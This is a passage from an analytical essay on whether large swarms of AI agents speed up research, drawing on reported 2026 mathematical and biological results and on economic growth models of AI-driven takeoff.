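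Results for cooperating agents are much harder to extrapolate. The statistical model in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues) explains about 37% of the variation in performance within the paper's own experiments, which covered 260 combinations. In an earlier version of the paper, with 180 combinations, the figure was 51%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a model that fits less well when researchers add new tasks is a poor guide to groups thousands of times larger. The model was better at picking the best way to organise a team, and was right in 87% of new cases.

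A million agents would also face obstacles that don't arise with ten. If a coordinator took one second to read each report, it would need more than 11 days to read a million of them. Copies of the coordinator could share the reading, but they would then have to combine their findings. A large part of the group could also accept a false claim before anyone checked it, a risk that Genewein and colleagues call a persuasion cascade. But a million agents could do things that ten can't, such as assign a separate reviewer to every step or try a thousand approaches to the same problem at once.

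OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve a form of the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, but that one success doesn't show how many agents the problem needed. To find out, researchers would have to give the same set of problems to groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, using the same model and a reliable way to check answers, and see which problems only the larger groups solved.

AlphaCode is one of the few systems with published results at the scale of a million attempts per problem, and its attempts were independent. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 attempts per problem to match the original's results with a million. In less than two years, improvements to the model and to how it chose its answers had cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of about 10,000.

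## What the mathematical and scientific results of 2026 show

DeepMind could compare two versions of AlphaCode because both had attempted the same kind of problem many times. The best-known AI results of 2026 can't be compared this way. In most cases, a company announced one success, achieved with whatever model and number of agents it had chosen. The runs differed greatly in size, length and amount of human help.

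| Result | How the AI worked | What people contributed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations (OpenAI, September) | Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours | Choice of problem | A proof that the equations can break down |
| Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI, September) | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Choice of problem, sharing of ideas between groups | 166 pages and a Lean proof |
| DNA search (Anthropic, September) | About 950 agents, 21 hours | Disputed | An enzyme system of unknown function |
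| October manuscripts (OpenAI) | Mostly one prompt per problem | Choice of about 4,000 problems | 722 manuscripts |
| Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic, November) | Claude with a mathematician, about six weeks | Choice of approach | 17 million lines of Lean |
| Invariant subspace problem (Anthropic, December) | An unreleased model | Confirmation of the argument | Five pages and a formal proof |

### How 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes

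The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. They treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that such a flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. C and D say that it can break down under a smooth outside force.

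OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D and described the run that produced it:

1. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. It set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages. It gave some groups versions A and B, and others C and D.
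3. Nearly 100 agents worked on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. In about 50 hours they proved that these equations can break down even with no outside force.
4. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, it switched the agents to that.
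5. The groups explored different approaches. After a while, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed them on in new prompts.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents, guided in this way, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

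It isn't clear how much human judgement went into the fifth step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between groups themselves, and quotes one of them, Dan Roberts, comparing the process to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups".

OpenAI explains how it divided the work between groups more clearly than how the agents divided it within each group, but its totals give some idea. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem. If all of this came from the 10,000 agents in the winning group, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages on average, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so unless many messages went to several agents at once, at least 94% of the pairs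 never communicated directly. The agents seem to have worked mostly alone and occasionally reported to a few others.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to a century of agent time. A single agent might need less time, because it wouldn't duplicate other agents' work. If Ord's estimates from small swarms held at this size, one agent could have matched the group in ten months to six years, provided it stayed reliable for that long. No company would have waited that long. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

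The Euler result used less than 1% as much agent time as the Navier–Stokes result. Navier–Stokes is a different problem, so 100 agents might not have been able to solve it, but a small group did produce the result that led OpenAI to concentrate on it. The large group started from that result and received the other groups' insights as it worked. Its success is therefore better evidence for sharing partial results than for making a huge number of independent attempts.

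### How original the Navier–Stokes proof is

Anyone can make a fluid reach infinite speed on paper by pushing it with an infinite force. The difficulty is to do it with a force that stays smooth. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, explain OpenAI's construction and replace parts of it with simpler ones. It begins with a vortex designed to break down at time t = 1. In their version, the speed at its centre grows as follows, where δ is a positive number smaller than 1/200:

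Speed is proportional to (1 − t)^(−(1 + δ)/2)

When the time left falls to a hundredth, the speed rises about tenfold. The core of the vortex becomes ten times narrower and slightly less than ten times shorter, so its shape becomes more stretched. Its volume falls by a factor of about 1,000. Energy depends on volume times speed squared, so the energy in the core falls to about a tenth, even though the speed grows without limit.

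This vortex doesn't satisfy the equations by itself. The mismatch, a stress inside the fluid, also becomes infinite, and an outside force that made up for it would not be smooth. The proof therefore adds rapid oscillations to the flow. Their average effect supplies the missing stress, so the outside force only has to make up for a smooth remainder.

Much of the strategy behind OpenAI's proof came from people. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had proved breakdown for a version of the Euler equations by combining an infinite sequence of smooth flows into one that breaks down. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the sum of the forces was not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the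 heroes of the story.

The step from a rough force to a smooth one still needed new ideas, and Lei and Ren credit OpenAI with two that they kept. One is a way to alter part of the vortex without disturbing the rest, by ensuring that five totals calculated across it have the correct values. The other is a set of conditions under which two families of oscillations can produce the required stress. The proof can use each family only in a positive amount, so the vortex must be designed to make the stress always point between the two directions the families provide.

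So the agents extended a published human programme rather than searching blindly or inventing a wholly new theory, and specialists found at least two of their ideas worth keeping. Less than three months after OpenAI released its manuscript, Lei and Ren had removed three stages of the construction and replaced an infinite series of corrections with a finite procedure. Their own proof still runs to more than a hundred pages. OpenAI's manuscript has 166, according to the reference list in Lei and Ren's earlier exposition, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026).

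Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the same programme using several companies' models, without any announced swarm. Buckmaster said that progress was slow for most of a year, but by 22 August 2026 they had a Lean-checked proof of breakdown for the Euler equations with a smooth force. The people and the programme stayed the same while the models improved, which suggests that better models sped up the work, although the pair's own understanding must have grown too. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, a flow that breaks down under the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force.

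### The October manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

A model given a single prompt gets little human guidance, but it can still use a lot of computation by reasoning for hours or starting many copies of itself. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes with a single prompt. OpenAI's account mentions follow-up prompts, but the allegation shows how easily someone could describe a run of 10,000 agents as solving a problem with a single prompt. The October batch is therefore strong evidence that the model could work without step-by-step help, but only weak evidence of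 how many attempts it needed.

Unusually, the batch came with a figure for how many problems the model had tried. The model made progress on roughly 9% of them. For the other 91%, a reader can't tell whether it lacked an idea or would have succeeded with a hundred times as many attempts. OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, a group that promotes proof-checking software, put the share of papers with computer-checkable proofs at about 45% in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

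The hundreds of papers in the batch probably include both routine extensions of known methods and new ideas, so it makes little sense to ask whether the batch as a whole was original. At least one idea in OpenAI's announcements that day became the starting point for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of x, which is a million when x is a trillion.

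In an earlier attempt, in August, someone at Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to resolve the hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt produced an unintended result about prime numbers. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. This is one of the few independent judgements that an AI system had an idea of its own.

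In October, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had been able to work through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". The proof of the full hypothesis followed a month later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alpöge's timeline, which runs for 41 days from OpenAI's announcement on 6 October of an idea called the Stepanov determinant.

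The idea is named after Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found an elementary way to prove an analogous statement about equations over finite number systems. To bound the number of solutions to an equation, he built a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros. If the polynomial's first m − 1 derivatives are also zero at each solution, each solution counts as m zeros, so the equation has at most d/m solutions. For example, if d = 1,000 and m = 20, it has at most 50.

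Whole numbers have no derivatives, so this counting trick, called multiplicity, is hard to reproduce for primes. Alpöge had been trying to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the primes. There they imitated multiplicity with theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift acts as one extra unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

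Alpöge says the proof descends from Stepanov's argument but also needed new ideas. One of the two ideas he set out to combine was new, and Claude then produced tens of steps that amazed him, such as the chain of lifts. Alpöge works for Anthropic and shares the credit, so he isn't a neutral judge, though he played down his own part. His guidance also makes it hard to know what Claude could have done alone. Between August and November, Anthropic gained Alpöge's approach, OpenAI's published idea and possibly a better model. Any of these might explain why the second attempt succeeded.

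Outside experts have had trouble judging the proof's originality because Alpöge released it only in Lean, as 17 million lines of code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement is the right one and that every step follows, but such a check doesn't identify which steps contain the idea. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. It is 265 pages long and still reduces the proof to thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

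The length of a proof is a poor guide to how much thought it required. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to reduce the 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the new version proves the same theorems. Most of the original code was evidently unnecessary, so its size was not a sign of brute force.

### A five-page counterexample

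The shortest of these papers is about the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators, or rules for transforming a space. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Similarly, any operator on a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, if there are at least two, maps some line into itself. For decades mathematicians asked whether every operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional space that physicists use in quantum mechanics, maps into itself some closed subspace that is smaller than the whole space but larger than the single point at zero.

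On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs such an operator. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

A wide search could not have found this operator by trying candidates one by one. There are infinitely many operators, and no routine test shows that a given one has no invariant subspace. Someone has to develop the operator and the proof together, which requires an idea. Part of that idea may be older, because Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s. The paper's originality depends on how far its construction departs from theirs.

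The paper is only five pages long, but it could still have come from a long search by many agents. For example, a thousand agents could have spent a month on failed constructions before one of them succeeded. The paper's brevity does make the result easy for people to study, and specialists should be able to find the decisive step far sooner than in 17 million lines of Lean.

### Searching DNA databases

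The clearest case of a wide search comes from biology. In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence against viruses that biologists adapted to edit genes. That is more than two years of agent time, but a swarm can finish in a small fraction of that time because agents can examine different genomes in parallel.

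Someone still had to decide which resemblances were interesting, and it is disputed who did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

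The result also illustrates how much it helps when a computer can check the answer. A computer confirmed the Navier–Stokes proof within a day, but by early October nobody knew what the new enzymes did. Finding out takes laboratory work that more agents can't speed up much.

### Successes, failures and unpublished work

Companies have little reason to announce a run that found nothing, so the published results make both models and swarms look more reliable than they are. Anthropic revealed its failed August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis when it had another result to present. OpenAI disclosed more than most companies. Its system wrote about 300 billion tokens in September, about 170 billion of them on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI reported solving only one of those, the Euler problem. But it had moved agents off the others within days, so its work on them wasn't a fair test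 of what the system could do.

A related worry is that AI may solve only the famous problems that happen to suit it. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, points out that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the test that would matter. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. It would be hard to argue that Anthropic picked the problem for being easy. This doesn't help with the question of quantity, though, because it doesn't show how many runs failed first.

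Unpublished human work may also have helped. OpenAI began its run because of a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and people can learn from even a vague rumour that someone has solved a problem that it is worth spending millions of dollars on. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all allegations about the proof's origins. OpenAI says that nobody there saw the pair's work before its release and that it accessed no specific user's data. The company thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. If so, some of the model's apparent originality came from Buckmaster and Alpöge.

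### Separating better models from more agents

Nobody has published a repeat of the Navier–Stokes run with a tenth of the agents, or with 10,000 copies of an older model, so it is unclear whether the success was due mainly to the new model or to the number of agents. A few hundred agents might have been enough if the model mattered more, and GPT-6 Astra might have succeeded too if the number of agents did. OpenAI also changed the model partway through, so even OpenAI may not be able to separate the two effects from its own records.

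Researchers could separate the two by running the earlier comparison of group sizes with both models:

| | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| **September's internal model** | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |

If the internal model succeeds in run 4 and GPT-6 Astra fails in run 3, the choice of model matters more than a hundredfold increase in the number of agents. If both runs succeed, more agents can make up for a weaker model, with roughly a hundred older agents matching one newer one. If only run 6 succeeds, the problem needed both the better model and more agents.

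Doing each run once wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's success would have looked the same whether its chance was 95% or 10%. Suppose the chance was 90% with 10,000 agents. If they had all worked independently, 1,000 agents would have had a 21% chance and 100 agents about 2%. A run with 1,000 agents would fail about four times in five by chance alone. Researchers would have to repeat every run or, better, use dozens of problems.

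Those problems can't include Navier–Stokes, because the proof is now public. Newer models will have it in their training data, and agents with internet access could look it up. The organisers would need open problems already stated in Lean, and they would have to announce the list in advance and publish every failure. They would also have to keep the human guidance constant, for example by allowing no prompts after the first, because a person who carries ideas between groups has more to pass on when there are more groups.

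Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $4 million in 2026 would cost at most about $60,000 in 2029, and a university could afford to repeat it.

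## What each account implies for the speed of takeoff

If the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls by at least three quarters each year, AI companies can afford to use more and more of it to improve AI. How long takeoff lasts then depends on how much progress each extra unit of research brings. Economists have a standard growth model for this, which they developed to explain human science.

### The growth model

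Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a company gets from a given amount of hardware, and let R be research effort. In the model:

Growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ is the penalty for parallel work that Ord estimated for swarms of agents. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, once the software is four times as efficient, the same team improves it half as fast.

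As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies and universities can hire. If R grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply this to the whole economy in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, assuming that the number of researchers grows 4% a year and productivity grows 1.25%. If λ is 1, β must be 3.2 to fit those figures. So each time technology doubles, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate.

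AI changes the model because better software supplies more researchers. A company with a fixed amount of hardware H can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A × H, which gives:

Growth rate of A = c × H^λ × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months:

| β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
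|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 months | 1.3 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 7 months | 29 months | 12 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. In the top row, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after a little over three years. This is hyperbolic growth, which Genewein and colleagues trace to a 1985 paper on AI by Ray Solomonoff. They add that frictions normally slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when that slowdown would come in AI research.

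Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past progress, but only if they agree on what counts as effort. Genewein and colleagues use a conservative estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If effort doubled each year over the same period, the ratio is about 1.6, and automated research would accelerate. If effort grew fourfold each year, as computing power for the largest training runs did, the ratio is about 0.8, and automated research would slow down. The forecast therefore depends on whether the scarce input was researchers or computers.

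This model contains a single feedback loop. Tom Davidson and three co-authors study several at once in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which treats innovation as a network of fields that help each other. Better software can help design better chips, for instance, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Loops that would each die out alone can produce explosive growth when combined. Suppose that doubling the research effort eventually makes software 74% more efficient and chips 23% faster. Neither gain is enough to double the effort again, but together they multiply it by 2.14. Each cycle of the combined loop takes longer, though, because manufacturing chips takes time.

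### Faster copies or more copies

A company that can afford 10,000 human-level researchers' worth of computation can run many copies or run fewer copies faster. The parallel penalty applies only to the number of copies, because a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. With N copies running at s times human speed:

Effective researchers = s × N^λ

| Copies | Speed | Effective researchers if λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.7 |
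|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1× | 100 | 631 |
| 100 | 100× | 1,000 | 2,512 |
| 1 | 10,000× | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With a penalty exponent of 0.5, 10,000 copies count as 100 researchers, while 100 copies running 100 times faster count as 1,000. A forecaster who multiplies copies by speed and then applies the penalty to the total will underestimate a system that gets its advantage from speed.

The table exaggerates the advantage of speed. Running one copy 100 times faster usually costs more than running 100 copies, since chips are most efficient when they serve many copies at once. A fast researcher also has to wait for results, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a test that takes a week on the available computers.

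*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion and considers how each would look from the inside and to human observers. Suppose a team of emulated engineers needs 18 months of thinking to double the speed of computers. Once they run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the endless series of doublings takes three years in total. Human observers would see an explosion. The engineers would experience 18 months of ordinary work for each doubling, and if their surroundings sped up with them, they wouldn't notice any acceleration.

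In an intelligence explosion, the system would also need fewer steps to reach a given result. Anything that can't be hurried, such as manufacturing a chip, limits a speed explosion, but a more intelligent system could get round some of these limits by finding a design that needs fewer prototypes.

### A limit on useful researchers

In the standard model, adding enough researchers can make the growth rate as high as one likes. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers joined it today, the factory wouldn't be twice as productive in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

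Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets people or machines divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes in it at once, and so would software for coordinating teams of agents. The useful research effort at any moment is the smaller of the effort available and the most that current technology can employ.

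Suppose a company has 1,000 AI researchers and could make good use of 100,000. If the number it has grows tenfold a year and the number it can use grows threefold, the company reaches the limit in just under four years. After that, its useful effort grows only threefold a year, however many researchers it adds.

Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research effort grows, the standard result holds and progress can explode.
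- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Trammell's limit can rise as the tools improve, unlike the limit in Amdahl's law, which is fixed for a given job. He thinks his limit has seldom been the main constraint, because there were fewer researchers than ways to employ them. Automation could reverse that, but it should also raise the limit considerably at first, since a new copy of an AI researcher doesn't need years of training and can read every colleague's code and experiment logs.

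A company couldn't avoid this coordination by running every possible experiment at once, because blind search is hopeless here too. Trammell calculates that even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure big enough to store all the possible models.

Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves, so it isn't clear which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and testing whether better coordination tools raise the number at which additional agents stop helping.

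### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and a company that automates research gets more researchers without necessarily getting more computers. How much the extra researchers speed up progress depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, but if it is near zero, more of either is little use without more of the other.

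Suppose researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally at the start, and the number of researchers then rises 1,000-fold while the computing power stays the same. Leaving out the parallel penalty, the combined research input grows as follows:

| σ | Growth in research input |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| Near 0 | Almost none |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimates of σ for frontier AI companies, and its two models produce opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and researchers are strong substitutes, so AI could keep improving itself without many more chips, but in the other model, σ is close to zero.

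The second model accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments near the size of the best current models. A company with a hundred times as much computing power as before can run a hundred times as many small tests. But if training its best model also takes a hundred times as much computing power, it can run only as many full-size tests as before. It therefore matters whether small tests are good enough. Scaling laws, which predict how well a large model will do from the results of smaller ones, suggest that they often are, although Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes fail. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing, and they propose randomised trials to settle the matter.

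Computing power for experiments is only one of the possible shortages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds human labour for the tasks that AI can't do, computing power to run the AI researchers, and computing power to train the improved model. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among running AI researchers, training models and doing experiments, so using more chips to run researchers leaves fewer for testing their ideas.

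### Brain emulations

The economist Robin Hanson described a world of cheap brain emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers would copy a small number of exceptionally productive people, and a typical emulation would run about 1,000 times faster than a human. Because a factory could produce workers as easily as machines, the supply of labour would no longer limit growth, and Hanson estimated that the economy would double every month or so. His forecast requires workers to be more numerous and faster than people, but not cleverer.

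The costs and speeds that forecasters expected in 2026 imply a much slower start. If an emulation costs at least $20,000 an hour, its cost has to fall 1,000-fold to match a worker paid $20 an hour. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of AI in general to fall fourfold each year, which would close that gap in five years. But most of that decline comes from better algorithms, and engineers who copied a brain without understanding it might be unable to simplify its algorithm. Better hardware alone provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and at that rate emulations would take 17 years to match the worker's wage.

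Emulated researchers could shorten this by designing better chips. But in the growth model, the software loop would help them little, because A hardly improves if nobody knows how to make the emulation more efficient. The feedback loop would have to depend on manufacturing new chips.

Takeoff could still be abrupt if computing power were already cheap when researchers solved the last problem in scanning a brain. The owner of the first emulation could run thousands of copies almost immediately. If computing power were the last obstacle instead, the first emulation would be slow and expensive, and more would follow gradually.

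Bostrom's 2014 book describes takeoff with a formula much like the growth model, in which intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by how strongly the system resists improvement. He also expected a second transition after emulation, in which emulated researchers would help build AI that doesn't copy the brain. On that view, emulation would start the takeoff and this AI would complete it.

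### Many human-level copies

A company that develops one human-level AI researcher can soon run a great many, so this account implies a sudden jump in research effort. If a company with 1,000 researchers adds a million equally capable copies and λ is 0.5, it progresses about 32 times as fast, provided it can coordinate the copies and has enough computers for their experiments. Whether the pace rises further depends on λ, β and Trammell's limit.

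MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate what such a workforce would do for technology in general. They assume that the effective number of researchers grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI's contribution equals that of humans. With no penalty for parallel work (a λ of 1), technology becomes about 50 times as productive, which would take more than 300 years at the usual rate. With a λ of 0.5, β has to be 1.6 to match the same history, and the same formula gives a 15-fold improvement, or about 220 years of progress. Progress would therefore be much faster than usual even with a severe penalty, if the penalty stays constant. A note in the paper, crediting Trammell, suggests that it might grow because a fast-growing workforce would do the easily divided tasks first.

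A rapid takeoff also requires the copies to be able to do nearly all of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let a company run more AI for the same money from improvements that let AI take over tasks that only people could do before. The tasks complement each other, so the whole project slows down if people still have to do some of them. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work almost instant and people take as long as before to do the rest, projects finish ten times faster, and a further millionfold gain in efficiency hardly helps. Only a gain in capability can then cause an explosion. If the abstraction barrier exists, forming new concepts might be one of the tasks left to people.

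Naam has a different reason for doubting that copies can drive self-improvement. He thinks large swarms gain speed but may gain little ability to solve harder problems. One way to put this into the growth model is to replace N^λ with the number of zeros in N. Going from 1,000 copies to a million then doubles the useful effort, whereas a λ of 0.5 would multiply it by 32. The loop then can't explode for any positive β, because the number of zeros in N grows more slowly than any power of A. Automation would still speed up research at first, but to keep research accelerating, the copies would have to become better researchers as well as more numerous.

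### Systems with better judgement

Research judgement, which AI researchers often call taste, is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. If computing power for experiments limits progress, better judgement helps even when running more copies of the AI doesn't, because needing half as many experiments has the same effect as doubling the computing power available for them.

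*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability with eight open-ended tasks like those in frontier AI research. The tested model designs experiments one after another, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them and reports the results. A run ends after 40 hours of computation on H100 chips or 120 hours of elapsed time. The project recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

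Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, did 2.3 times as well as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach an expert's score with less than half the computing power. An average run also cost about a thirtieth as much as a human's. If the result held for AI research generally, replacing human judgement with the model's would be like giving a company 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model, that could more than double the pace of progress, while adding a thousand researchers with the old judgement would barely increase it.

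By this measure, the leading models' efficiency doubled every 3 months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by scores at the end of a run, it doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ because returns diminish within a run. If an expert's score has almost stopped rising, the expert might need several times as much computing power to raise it slightly, so a model that quickly reaches the higher score appears much more efficient. Anyone who bases a forecast on the 3-month trend therefore assumes that saving computing power on such tasks matters more than the quality of the final result.

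TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a good one. Two other benchmarks suggest that models are weaker at this. Anthropic tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had compared. It estimated that other human researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time, and the models agreed less often. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Both tests depend on human opinions about what is worth studying, which could be wrong. Still, if a system designs excellent experiments but needs people to choose the questions, those people would limit how fast research can go.

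Better judgement could produce the shortest takeoff, because it eases several limits at once. A system with good judgement wastes fewer experiments and divides work among its copies more sensibly, which raises λ. Gains in judgement could also be self-reinforcing, since working out how to train better judgement is a research problem that requires judgement.

### Systems that must learn from physical experiments

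Faster thinking saves little time if AI has to test its ideas in the physical world, as with the biologist who waits for cells to grow. If a discovery takes 60 one-month experiments that each depend on the last, even a million copies of the AI would need five years. More laboratories would let them try more alternatives each month, and better judgement might reduce the 60 experiments to 30.

AI research is unusual in that most of its experiments run on computers, so a software explosion could happen even if biology and engineering remained slow. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, separates software progress from physical progress by measuring takeoff in physical technology. Cotra supposes that AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers from 2028, then asks how many years of progress at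 the old human pace fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI improves itself within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting system then takes only months or even days to develop technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI can't accelerate like this until machines have also automated the physical industries it depends on, including chip manufacturing and power generation. This slower takeoff would still transform the world within a few years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk of catastrophe expect no takeoff at all, because they think automated science would speed up research only modestly, or just keep it from slowing down.

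The need for physical experiments counts strongly against the final step of the fast view, in which centuries of progress take days. It counts less against the software explosion, unless AI has to learn from the physical world to become better at AI research. In that case, work in laboratories and with robots would delay both the software explosion and the final step.

### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

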